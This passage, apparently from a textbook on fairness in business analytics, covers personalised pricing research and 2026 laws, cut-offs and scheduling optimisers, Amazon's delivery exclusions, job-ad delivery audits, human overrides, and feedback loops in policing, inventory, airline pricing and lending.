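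Whether personalised prices help a disadvantaged group depends on why its members are or are not sensitive to price. People who can easily afford a kettle are usually rich, but they can have the same demand curve as people who have nowhere else to buy one, who may well be poor.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The site randomly offered thousands of new customers monthly prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used the responses to train a model that predicted each customer's sensitivity to price from a few facts about the business, and then tested the model's prices on new customers. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19%. More than 60% of customers were better off, but the rest lost more in total than those customers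 gained.

Charging two prices instead of one can lower the price for most customers and still leave customers worse off overall. In the kettle example, 60% of customers pay less under two prices, but the minority who pay $25 lose more than the majority gain. Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the actual price. Per 100 customers, it falls from about $240 with one price to $180 with two.

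Dubé and Misra also found that personalised pricing could count as an improvement if gains to the worst-off customers carry extra weight. But the customers in the study were businesses, so "worst-off" does not mean poor households. Dubé and Misra measured gains against the best single price, which was well above the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a customer could gain by this measure and still pay more than before.

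In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) used data from a ride-hailing platform where drivers bid for trips. They estimated that personalised prices would reduce consumer surplus by 2.5% but increase the total gain to riders, drivers and the platform by 5.2%.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) similarly reports that, according to the limited research, personalised pricing probably raises profits and leaves some customers better off and others worse off. The more sophisticated it becomes, the less likely customers are to benefit. In the extreme case, a monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay would charge exactly that, leaving buyers no surplus. Competition normally prevents this, but the FTC cites a theoretical study by Rhodes and Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when only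 some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can.

### State and city laws in late 2026

No federal statute bans personalised pricing, so states and cities have been writing their own rules. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted more than 100 state and federal bills in 2026 on the use of personal data in pricing. The table shows the status of the main ones.

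| Law | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | In force since November 2025 | Sellers must tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Legislature passed it on June 4, 2026; still unsigned in mid-November | Would ban individual prices based on personal data |
| Maryland, Protection from Predatory Pricing Act | In force since October 1, 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a customer more for untaxed food |
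| Connecticut, part of a privacy law | Takes effect February 1, 2027 | Bans surveillance pricing by retailers and food-delivery services; other sellers must disclose increases |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Governor signed it on July 23, 2026; takes effect August 1, 2027 | Bans surveillance pricing of groceries, including household goods |
| Seattle | Mayor signed it in October 2026 | Bans surveillance pricing |
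| New York City | Council passed it 44–5 on November 12, 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature | Bans surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation |

New York's disclosure act requires a notice reading "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A bill that Governor Kathy Hochul has yet to sign would ban prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income and real-time location (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, Reuters). It would still allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as teachers and older people. Smalley reports that supporters worry Hochul will sign the bill but weaken it through a New York procedure for amending passed bills. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed New York City's bill but had not yet signed it when the privacy group EPIC urged him to in *New York City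 Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

If the kettle shop sold groceries, it could probably keep its two prices in Maryland, where the law allows prices that reflect differences in supply or demand between locations. The shop could argue that having a rival nearby is such a difference. New Jersey's exception covers only reasonable differences in cost, and the shop's costs are the same everywhere, so an algorithm that used each customer's location to choose between $17.50 and $25 would probably be illegal there.

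The shop could also use discounts to get around pricing restrictions, by setting a list price of $25 and sending a $7.50 coupon to everyone near a rival. Maryland permits promotional offers and temporary discounts. New Jersey requires the conditions for a discount to be public and uniform, which would make this harder to hide. In a July letter to the FTC about Uber and Lyft, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a fake discount creates a sense of urgency that can stop customers from comparing prices.

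Most of these laws restrict the use of personal data, whether or not one group pays more. A supermarket chain that sets higher shelf prices at branches far from competitors uses no data about any shopper, but the average prices for groups A and B could still be $19 and $22.

Maryland's law comes closest to addressing group differences. It restricts the use of data that identifies a legally protected trait, "directly or by implication", if the effect is to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. This could cover some proxy variables, and it depends on effect, not intent, unlike the CFPB's 2026 rule for credit. But only Maryland's Attorney General can sue, and only after giving the firm 45 days to correct the violation. New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their loss, but FPF notes that nobody yet knows how a court would calculate that loss. In the shop's case, a customer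 who paid $25 might claim a loss of $7.50, measured against the lowest price, or $5.29, measured against the single price the shop would otherwise have charged.

### The FTC's moves in autumn 2026

The FTC acknowledges in its policy statement of August 19 that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it proposes to treat undisclosed personalisation as a likely violation wherever customers reasonably expect everybody to see the same price. A seller would have to disclose that the price is personal, how it set the price and what types of data it used. The FTC's examples of practices that would raise concerns include a grocer that charges more for milk because a customer has several children, and a ride-hailing company that charges more because a rider has no competitor's app on her phone.

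The second example works like the kettle shop, except that the rider lacks another app rather than a nearby competitor. Disclosure might prompt that rider to install another app, but it would do less for a kettle buyer who learns she is paying extra because the nearest competitor is 40 miles away. The FTC took no position on whether a fully disclosed personal price could still be unfair. Its statement, published for public comment, would not bind firms or the commission. In February, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) and student groups had asked for a national rule instead.

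On October 28, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. It also asked how ride-hailing and delivery companies set drivers' pay, which may depend on a driver's phone use or record of accepting jobs. The orders are part of a market study, and *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) stresses that they are not a finding that any company broke the law.

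Several of the companies deny personalising prices. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, quotes Delta as saying that it has never used or tested fares that target individual customers based on personal data. JetBlue says its fares depend on demand and seat availability. Target says only that it does not use personal information to raise prices, which is a narrower denial. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the first answers are due in mid-December 2026. The FTC has asked the companies for the inputs and procedures they use to set prices and pay. Those records could show whether the companies personalise prices, but finding out whether one racial or income group pays more would also require data on customers' race and income.

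## From score to action: cut-offs, optimisation and human overrides in operations

The kettle shop's forecasts were correct. The price gap came from the next step, the search for the most profitable price. Every business analytics model needs a step that turns its predictions into actions that affect people. This step may be a cut-off, a program that searches for the cheapest plan, an auction, or an employee who decides whether to follow the recommendation.

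### Cut-offs and limited places

A cut-off turns small differences in scores into large differences in treatment. Suppose a lender gains g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. Lending to an applicant whose chance of repaying is s pays off on average if

s × g > (1 − s) × l, which means s > l/(g + l)

If the lender gains $200 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default, the cut-off is an 83.3% chance of repayment. An applicant with an 84% chance of repaying is worth $8 to the lender on average, and one with an 83% chance costs it $4. The difference to the lender is only $12, but only the first applicant gets a loan.

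The height of the cut-off also matters. Suppose the scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The table shows how many of 1,000 applicants in each group the lender would accept.

| Cut-off | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's average | 500 | 309 | 62% |
| One standard deviation higher | 159 | 67 | 42% |
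| Two standard deviations higher | 23 | 6 | 27% |

The scores are the same in every row, so a firm that becomes more selective can fall further below the four-fifths mark without changing its model. Refusal rates give the opposite impression because they look almost equal in the last row, at 97.7% for A and 99.4% for B.

Often the firm has a fixed number of places and no natural cut-off, so it ranks people and works down the list, as the hospital did when it enrolled patients above the 97th percentile in its care programme. Whether someone gets a place then depends on who else is on the list. A coarse score may also leave more people tied than there are places. In the first lender's figures, 800 applicants from A and 400 from B had the same 90% score. If the lender could fund only 600 loans, a lottery would give about 400 to A and 200 to B. If it served whoever applied first, and A's members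 heard about the loans a day earlier, all 600 could go to A.

### Overbooking the patients who may not come

Many operational systems choose a whole plan at once, such as a timetable or a delivery route. The analyst writes an objective, a formula that scores each plan, and a program called an optimiser searches for the plan with the lowest score. The objective usually adds up the burdens on everybody, and the total doesn't depend on who bears them.

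Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this in medical scheduling, using data from a large specialty clinic. Patients who miss appointments leave doctors idle, so clinics book more patients than they have slots. Predictive overbooking uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of coming, and then an optimiser chooses the schedule that minimises

schedule cost = a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime

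In the cheapest schedule, the patients least likely to attend generally get a shared slot or the slot right after it. At this clinic, Black patients were more likely to miss appointments.

In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Patients c, d and e are Black, and a and b are not. Suppose that a and b each have a 90% chance of coming, that the others each have a 50% chance, and that every visit takes exactly half an hour.

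| Patient | Appointment | Average wait if the patient comes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9:00 | 0 minutes |
| d and e | 9:30, shared | 7.5 minutes each |
| c | 10:00 | 7.5 minutes |
| b | 10:30 | 3.75 minutes |

If d comes, there is a 50% chance that e does too, in which case one of them waits half an hour. Patient c waits if both d and e come, and b waits only if c, d and e all come. Putting the two reliable patients in the shared slot instead would raise the total expected waiting time from about 15 minutes to about 43. The optimiser's choice is therefore reasonable, and the predictions are accurate. But patients who do come, like d, wait because people with similar records often miss their appointments.

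On the clinic's data, the standard method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The researchers then tried four changes, two to the predictions and two to the objective.

| Method | How much longer Black patients wait | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None (the benchmark) |
| Give every patient the same chance of coming | 0% | 14% |
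| Predict without postcode, marital status, employment and similar inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

Removing the socio-economic inputs left a gap because a patient's history of missed appointments is also related to race. The last method kept the full predictions and changed only whose waiting time entered the objective. The standard objective counted ten extra minutes for a Black patient the same as ten for anyone else, so it did not reward spreading them out. Under the new one, a schedule can score well on waiting only if the group that waits longest waits less. Total cost probably rose so little because a full clinic has many schedules with nearly the same total cost, and the optimiser could choose one that shared the bad slots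 more evenly.

In INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris calls this "a rare win-win-win situation". That is a little generous, because if total waiting hardly changes and Black patients wait less, some other patients must wait longer. The figures are also for schedules calculated from one clinic's data, so they don't show how patients would respond to the new appointments.

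The clinic's software needs each patient's race to do this. Shanklin and colleagues noted in 2022 that American law regulated the explicit use of race much more closely in lending, housing and hiring than in scheduling appointments. Clinics that take federal money are still subject to civil-rights law, so the legality of using race in scheduling isn't settled. The method that ignores race might be easier to defend, but it left an 8% gap.

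A clinic can use the same prediction for different actions. *MedLog*, a system for recording what medical AI does, has been tried on a no-show model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), staff who see a high risk may overbook the slot or contact the patient. If the risk is overestimated, the patient waits longer when the slot is overbooked but only gets an unnecessary phone call when staff contact them. An analyst therefore needs to know what the staff do with a group's high scores to tell whether the scores harm it.

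### Where Amazon delivered the same day

In April 2016, Bloomberg compared census data with the areas where Amazon Prime members could get free same-day delivery. According to GeekWire's report of the findings, Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In New York, Amazon left out the Bronx and some majority-Black parts of Queens. In Boston, it left out three postal codes in Roxbury, a mainly Black neighbourhood, but served all the surrounding neighbourhoods. In Chicago, according to Fortune (2016), the service covered about 2.2 million people and excluded about half a million on the mostly Black South Side.

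Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race in choosing which areas to serve. The company said it looked first for postal codes with many Prime members, and also considered distance to a warehouse, local demand and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. every day. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) also reported Amazon's explanation that excluded areas usually had too few members to justify sending vans.

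Suppose a delivery van needs 100 orders a day to cover its costs, and one member in 50 orders something each day. A postal code then needs 5,000 members to get the service. If two postal codes have 20,000 residents each, the one with 30% membership has 6,000 members and gets the service, while the one with 20% has 4,000 and does not. Those 4,000 people pay the same subscription fee as members in the other code. Because the rule applies to the whole postal code, a household that orders every day can't get the service if too few of its neighbours subscribe.

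Roxbury's exclusion is hard to explain by distance, since vans were already driving to the neighbourhoods around it. An optimiser that evaluated each ZIP code separately would overestimate the cost of serving Roxbury, because adding it to existing routes costs less than serving it alone. Amazon's calculations are not public, so it's unclear whether it made this mistake or found the area unprofitable even on a shared route.

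Amazon soon promised same-day delivery throughout Boston, and within about two weeks of Bloomberg's report it promised to serve every postal code in all 27 cities where it offered the service. Retail Dive reported that Amazon also told the Congressional Black Caucus it would cover all postal codes in new cities. In effect, the company added a constraint to its objective, so that it could still choose which cities to enter by counting members but could no longer exclude neighbourhoods within them.

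### The District of Columbia's suit

A later dispute concerned slower delivery to 20019 and 20020, two mainly Black postal codes east of the Anacostia River in Washington. The DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* alleges that Amazon stopped sending its own vans there in June 2022 and relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in the two codes had arrived within two days. In 2023 the share was 25% in one and 24% in the other, while the share across the District rose above 74%. About 48,000 Prime members lived in the two codes and still paid the full price.

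Amazon gave a different reason than in 2016. A spokesperson told ABC News that the company had acted solely to protect drivers after people attacked them in the two areas. So this was a management decision, and nothing in the complaint suggests that a predictive model made it. As in the earlier case, though, the firm applied one decision to an entire postal code.

The Attorney General sued Amazon under consumer-protection law, not for discrimination. The complaint accepted that Amazon could change its operations for safety but argued that it had broken the law by hiding the change and misleading members who complained about delays. The parties settled on October 1, 2026. According to the Attorney General's statement, published in *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), Amazon will pay $7.25 million in refunds and $1 million in penalties. Affected members will get back nearly half of the fees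 they paid during the exclusion. Amazon had resumed full service in April 2026.

The settlement does not forbid Amazon from excluding areas again, but it requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions if it does. A resident who learned of an exclusion could cancel Prime, but would still get slower deliveries than someone across the river.

### Job advertisements that reached fewer women

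Online advertising platforms use auctions to decide which ads each person sees. When someone opens a web page, the platform compares bids from advertisers who want to reach that person, usually adjusting each bid for how likely the person is to respond.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) ran the same advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in about 190 countries. They set it to reach men and women alike, but fewer women than men saw it. Price explained the gap better than discrimination the algorithm had learned from its data or users. Many advertisers want to reach younger women, so showing them any advertisement costs more, and an algorithm that maximises views for a given budget will show the advertisement to men instead. The algorithm was less likely to have learned from women ignoring such advertisements, because women who saw this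 one were more likely than men to click on it.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women visit a website, and an employer bids $5 per thousand views for all of them. Because shops are competing for the women, the highest rival bid is $4 for half of the men but only a quarter of the women, and $8 for everyone else. The employer wins 5,000 views by men and 2,500 by women. If the winner pays the runner-up's bid, these views cost $4 per thousand. To reach 5,000 women, the employer would have to win another 2,500 views at $8 per thousand, which would raise the cost of reaching women from $10 to $30, compared with $20 for the same number of men.

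Neither the employer nor the shops that outbid it did anything to exclude women. A separate campaign for women with a larger budget would fix the imbalance, but American employers can no longer target job advertisements by sex on Facebook. Facebook removed that option for job, housing and credit advertisements under a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups. The change stops employers from excluding women, but also from paying extra to reach them.

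Later audits found a separate cause. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs with identical audience settings. The audience reached was about 90% male for lumber jobs and about 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. Rival bids alone can't easily explain this difference, because the advertisements were aimed at the same people. The platform's estimate of who would find an advertisement relevant had changed with its content.

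*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, tested whether qualifications could explain why platforms show some job advertisements to more men and others to more women. The researchers advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ in their mix of men and women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, the share of women in the audience differed between the two advertisements, and qualifications could not explain the difference. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn. In a 2024 audit, they found that Meta, Facebook's owner, showed advertisements for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than advertisements for comparable public universities.

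These measurements cover audiences, so they don't show how many people missed a job or chose a worse college as a result. They do show that checking an advertiser's settings is not enough. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that compares the people who saw a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

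### A tool that helped Black hosts who used it

Decision-makers may also be free to ignore the model, in which case its effect on a group of them depends on how many use it and how much it helps those who do.

Airbnb offers its hosts a tool that sets their nightly prices automatically. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied its effect in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). Before the tool, white hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with comparable properties and locations. Among hosts who adopted it, the average price fell by 5.7% but daily revenue rose by 8.6%, because lower prices brought in more bookings. The revenue gap between white and Black hosts in this group shrank by about 71%. But Black hosts were much less likely to adopt the tool, so the gap across all hosts grew.

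An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose white hosts earn $100 a day and Black hosts $88. The tool adds $5 for a white user and $13 for a Black user, which cuts the gap among users from $12 to $4. If 40% of white hosts and 10% of Black hosts use it, the averages are

- white hosts: 100 + 0.4 × 5 = $102.00
- Black hosts: 88 + 0.1 × 13 = $89.30

The overall gap is now $12.70. It grows whenever uptake multiplied by the gain per user is larger for the group that was already ahead. A firm that tested the tool only on its users would report a success.

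The study compared hosts who chose the tool with hosts who didn't. The two groups may differ in ways the data don't capture, so the size of the gains is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial. The obvious remedy is to get more Black hosts to use the tool. The researchers found that its recommendations didn't depend on the host's race, but argued that ignoring race may lead to worse prices, especially for Black hosts, if guests respond differently to their listings.

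They might, since discrimination by hosts against guests is well documented on the site. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,801 Airbnb hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept a request from a guest with an African-American-sounding name than from one with a white-sounding name.

### When staff overrule the score

Inside a firm, employees usually decide whether to accept a model's recommendations. At Earnest, for example, underwriters could change prices without written guidance. Research has found that some people distrust a model after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion), while others accept its recommendations without checking them (automation bias). Either tendency creates a disparity only if it affects some groups more than others.

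The clearest evidence that human overrides don't necessarily remove bias comes from courts. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and recommended releasing lower-risk defendants without a cash payment. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities increased. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a hypothetical case and varied the defendant's wealth. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one. Even when a score is equally accurate for two groups, decision-makers can use it to justify leniency towards one and severity towards the other.

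To see how overrides change a disparity, let m be the share of a group whom the lender's model would accept, r the share of those acceptances that loan officers reverse, and o the share of refusals that they reverse. The group's final acceptance rate is

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)o = o + m(1 − r − o)

If officers reverse decisions at the same rates in both groups, the gap in acceptance becomes

(m_A − m_B)(1 − r − o)

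In the first lender's figures, the model accepted 80% of A and 40% of B. If officers reverse 5% of all decisions at random, the gap falls from 40 points to 36, and the lender makes some more bad loans. Random reversals take no judgement, so a narrower gap is not evidence that the officers are correcting the model. The gap can widen if officers reverse decisions at different rates for the two groups. If they leave every acceptance alone but reverse 20% of A's refusals and only 5% of B's, the lender accepts 84% of A and 43% of B, a gap of 41 points. It also refuses 570 people in B with the same scores as the 40 people in A whose refusals the officers reversed.

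Whether this is unfair depends on what the officers knew. On average, the refused applicants have a 40% chance of repaying. But if an officer has seen an applicant's signed contract for a new job, which the file omits, that applicant's real chance might be 90%, and the override is a good decision. The lender can check by tracking whether the loans are repaid. If the 40 extra borrowers in A repay at the 40% rate typical of their class, the officers added only their own preference.

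De-Arteaga and colleagues cite retail research in which store managers improved on an automatic stock-reordering system by using information it lacked. A manager may know, for example, that a street festival will close the road on Saturday. Discretion over prices helped only for some types of product. In other settings, discretion helped with unusual or complex quotes or clients, where a model has few similar cases to learn from. In routine cases, employees mostly see information the model has already used.

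Even staff with better information may not correct a model that is wrong about a whole group. Doctors in the care-management programme could examine their patients, but their choices barely raised the Black share of those enrolled. They were responding to the algorithm's referrals, so a sick patient whose score was too low for a referral would not have reached them. An override can only correct cases that reach someone with the authority and time to review them. If a lender lets officers review acceptances but not refusals, they cannot help the 240 people in B who would have repaid.

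## Feedback loops: when decisions shape the next data

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions change the people it later assesses or the data it later uses. If the algorithm never refers a sick patient, or the lender refuses a reliable applicant, that person is missing from next year's data. Missing repayment records can distort a model even if the lender fits it only once. If the lender refits the model every few months, it trains each version on data that the previous version helped to produce, so an early error can persist or grow.

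### Five routes back into the data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and sorted the loops by what the decision changes. They matched each loop to the biases in Suresh and Guttag's list that it can affect.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it can feed | Business example |
|---|---|---|---|
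| Sampling | Who comes to the firm | Representation bias | A voice assistant misunderstands people with foreign accents, so they stop using it, and its new data come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Historical bias | An applicant who is refused a loan can't buy the van she needs for work, and earns less |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Measurement bias | A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, but an equally reliable person whom the lender refused does not |
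| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Representation bias | A lender refits its model using only the applicants it accepted |
| Outcome | The outcome, before the firm records it | Measurement bias | A lender charges a high rate to someone who looks risky, and the higher payments cause a default |

Lending can involve all five types of loop at once. An individual loop and a feature loop may look identical to the lender, which sees lower credit scores in B either way. Better records, such as evidence of rent payments, can correct the scores only in the feature loop, where refusals did not make people poorer but kept them from building a credit record.

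Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision. For example, an applicant might open several credit lines to improve her score without becoming more able to repay.

They also simulated each loop on an invented online platform with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups. In the sampling loop test, users left if the platform did not recommend a certain item to them, and new users tended to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The second group was less interested in the item to begin with, and after 10,000 steps it had shrunk from 504 users to 89.

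### Two shops with the same fraud rate

The best-known feedback loop involves police patrols. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, to look for drug offences. They used the city's past crime records and estimated from public-health data where drug users lived. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

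*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens with a model that also applies to a retailer looking for fraud. Suppose a chain has two shops, and 10% of transactions at each are fraudulent. Its database contains 60 past frauds from the first shop and 40 from the second, perhaps because an earlier manager checked the first more often. The chain can check 100 transactions a day and adds every fraud it finds to the database.

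| How the chain assigns checks and counts frauds | First shop's total after 30 days | Second shop's total | First shop's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks go to the shop with more records | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Checks are in proportion to records | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Checks are in proportion to records, and the chain divides each fraud it finds by the shop's share of checks | 360 | 340 | 51% |

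Under the first rule, the second shop never gets another check, so the chain can't discover that the two are alike. Under the second rule, the first shop gets 60 checks on the first day and the second gets 40. On average, the chain finds six frauds at the first shop and four at the second, so the shares stay about the same, with small random changes. The third rule divides each count by the shop's share of the checks, so the six frauds count as 6/0.6 = 10 and the four count as 4/0.4 = 10. Each shop's total then grows by an average of ten a day, and the original difference of 20 matters less and less.

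Ensign and colleagues represent the second rule as an urn containing 60 red balls and 40 black ones. To decide where to make each check, the chain draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If the check finds a fraud, the chain adds another ball of that colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that follows the beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40. This value averages 60% and usually lies between about 50% and 70%. If the urn started with only six red balls and four black ones, the average would still be 60%, but the share could easily settle anywhere from 30% to 86%. A few early records can therefore determine for years where the chain looks, even though the true fraud rates are equal.

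Ensign and colleagues proved that if the true rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the urn eventually fills almost entirely with the colour of the shop with more fraud, whose correct share would be 52%. This can take a very long time. If the shop with the 11% rate starts with 40 of the 100 records, it would take nearly two years to reach half of all records and billions of years to reach 90%. Discarding old data speeds this up. If the chain deleted 1% of its records at random each day, the shop would reach 90% in about seven years. Ensign and colleagues included this kind of decay in their simulations because PredPol gives less weight to older crimes.

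The simulations used estimated rates of drug offences in pairs of Oakland districts. In the pair with the most recorded crime, allocating officers in proportion to those rates would have sent 56.7% of them to the first district, but the urn model ended up sending all of them there.

Police also learn of crimes from residents' calls, which don't depend on where officers patrol. A chain might also hear of frauds from customers who find false charges on their cards. Such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. Suppose the shops have fraud rates of 10% and 20%, and the chain gives equal weight to the frauds it finds and those that customers report. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the second shop's share settles at 73% instead of the correct 67%.

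Their remedy discards some of the findings. If the first shop gets 60 of 100 checks, which find 6 frauds, and the second gets 40, which find 4, the chain keeps each fraud from the first shop with a probability of 40% and each fraud from the second with a probability of 60%. On average it keeps 2.4 from each. Dividing each shop's frauds by its share of checks makes the same correction without discarding data. The chain could also compare frauds per check, which is 10% at both shops. PredPol can't make that kind of comparison because its only input is the record of incidents. In simulations, applying the remedy to PredPol's input brought its predictions close to the correct split, though they still fluctuated a lot.

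The remedy assumes that a check is equally likely to find a fraud at every shop. If investigators look harder at the first shop's transactions, they will find more frauds per check there, and neither version of the remedy corrects for that. Ensign and colleagues similarly warn that crime reports are less reliable in some areas than others.

### Sales that the stock limits

A shop that runs out of milk at noon does not know how many people came for milk in the afternoon. Its sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller, and statisticians call such data censored. If the firm treats sales as demand, it will underestimate how much milk an understocked branch needs.

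Suppose a supermarket chain has one branch in a neighbourhood where most people belong to group A and another where most belong to group B. On any day, demand for fresh vegetables at each branch is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 boxes. The chain used to send 120 boxes to the first branch and 80 to the second. It now automatically sets each branch's stock at its average sales plus 1.28 standard deviations, a common formula for meeting demand on 90% of days.

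- The branch in A sells 80, 100 or 120 boxes, so its average is 100 and its standard deviation is 16.3. The formula gives 121 boxes.
- The branch in B sells 80 boxes every day, so its average is 80 and its standard deviation is zero. The formula gives 80 boxes.

The branch in B will receive 80 boxes for as long as the formula runs, even though it sells out every day and has the same demand as the other branch. The formula underestimates both the average demand and how much it varies. A few larger deliveries would reveal the mistake.

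With a lower target, stock can fall even at a well-stocked branch. To meet demand on 70% of days, the chain would add only 0.52 standard deviations to the recorded average. The branch in A would then get 109 boxes, which would cap its sales on the busiest days and lower its recorded average. The next calculation would give 102 boxes, and the stock would keep falling towards 80.

Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024), in *Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, found a similar pattern when they applied a stocking rule of this kind to a year of daily hobby-product sales in Wisconsin. They treated the real sales as the true demand and simulated the stock. With a 70% target, a conventional forecast was accurate until the first shortage, in the fifth week, but never recovered from it. With an 80% target, it was 42 units a day too low on average, and with a 99% target, only 10. A forecasting method that accounts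 for the censoring was 7 to 9 units too low at these targets and did not spiral.

A manager would probably notice the collapse. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls it unrealistic because any inventory manager would override such a forecast. According to *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), most research on this stocking problem assumes the firm can learn about demand by varying its stock. It is not clear which rule a firm should use if it has only past sales records.

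Airlines knew of a related problem earlier, which Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. An airline that sells the same seats at $100 and $70 has to decide how many to reserve for people who will pay $100. Reserving one more seat gives up a sure $70 for a chance of $100, which is worthwhile if that chance is above 70%. The usual rule therefore sets the number of reserved seats so that demand at $100 exceeds it on 70% of flights.

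The airline estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales. But some customers who would pay $100 will buy a $70 ticket if one is available. The more cheap seats the airline offers, the more of these customers buy them, and the lower high-fare demand appears to be. The airline then reserves fewer high-fare seats on the next flight, and the process repeats.

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) gave an example in an earlier conference paper with the same title. A flight has 100 seats, and the cheap fare is 70% of the expensive one. On average, 50 customers want only a cheap ticket, 50 will buy either and 50 want only an expensive one, and they arrive in that order. The best policy is to reserve 95 seats for the expensive fare. An airline that overlooks the flexible customers would reserve 70, which is wrong but not disastrous. Suppose it then updates that number from its sales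 after every flight. The cheap seats nearly always sell out, so high-fare sales cannot exceed the number of reserved seats. The rule requires high-fare demand to exceed that number on 70% of flights, so the airline keeps lowering the number until it reaches the worst possible value.

The spiral can occur even if the airline also counts customers who arrive after the flight is full, because a flexible customer who has bought a cheap ticket is never counted as high-fare demand. A supermarket could make the same mistake in a poor neighbourhood by stocking only its budget range and then treating the sales as proof that nobody there wants anything else.

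Shortages can also reduce real demand. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a simulated environment for testing inventory methods, includes an option in which customers lose goodwill quickly after a shortage and regain it slowly. If customers behave this way, people in B's neighbourhood eventually shop elsewhere. The branch's low sales then accurately reflect its demand, and a statistical correction for censoring would no longer help.

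### Predictions that change the outcome

A stocking formula affects how much of the demand a firm sees, while a lender's prediction can change whether a borrower repays, because it can affect the interest rate. A three-year loan of $5,000 costs about $161 a month at 10% interest and $212 a month at 30%. Someone who can spare $180 a month will repay the loan at the lower rate and default at the higher one.

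Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when a firm uses a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning this distribution is fixed, and the analyst looks for the model that fits it best. Here it changes with the model, so the error to worry about is

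PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

"Performative Prediction" defines performative risk as a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. Firms usually respond to changing data by retraining, fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced. If repeated retraining converges, the result is a performatively stable model, which further retraining would leave unchanged.

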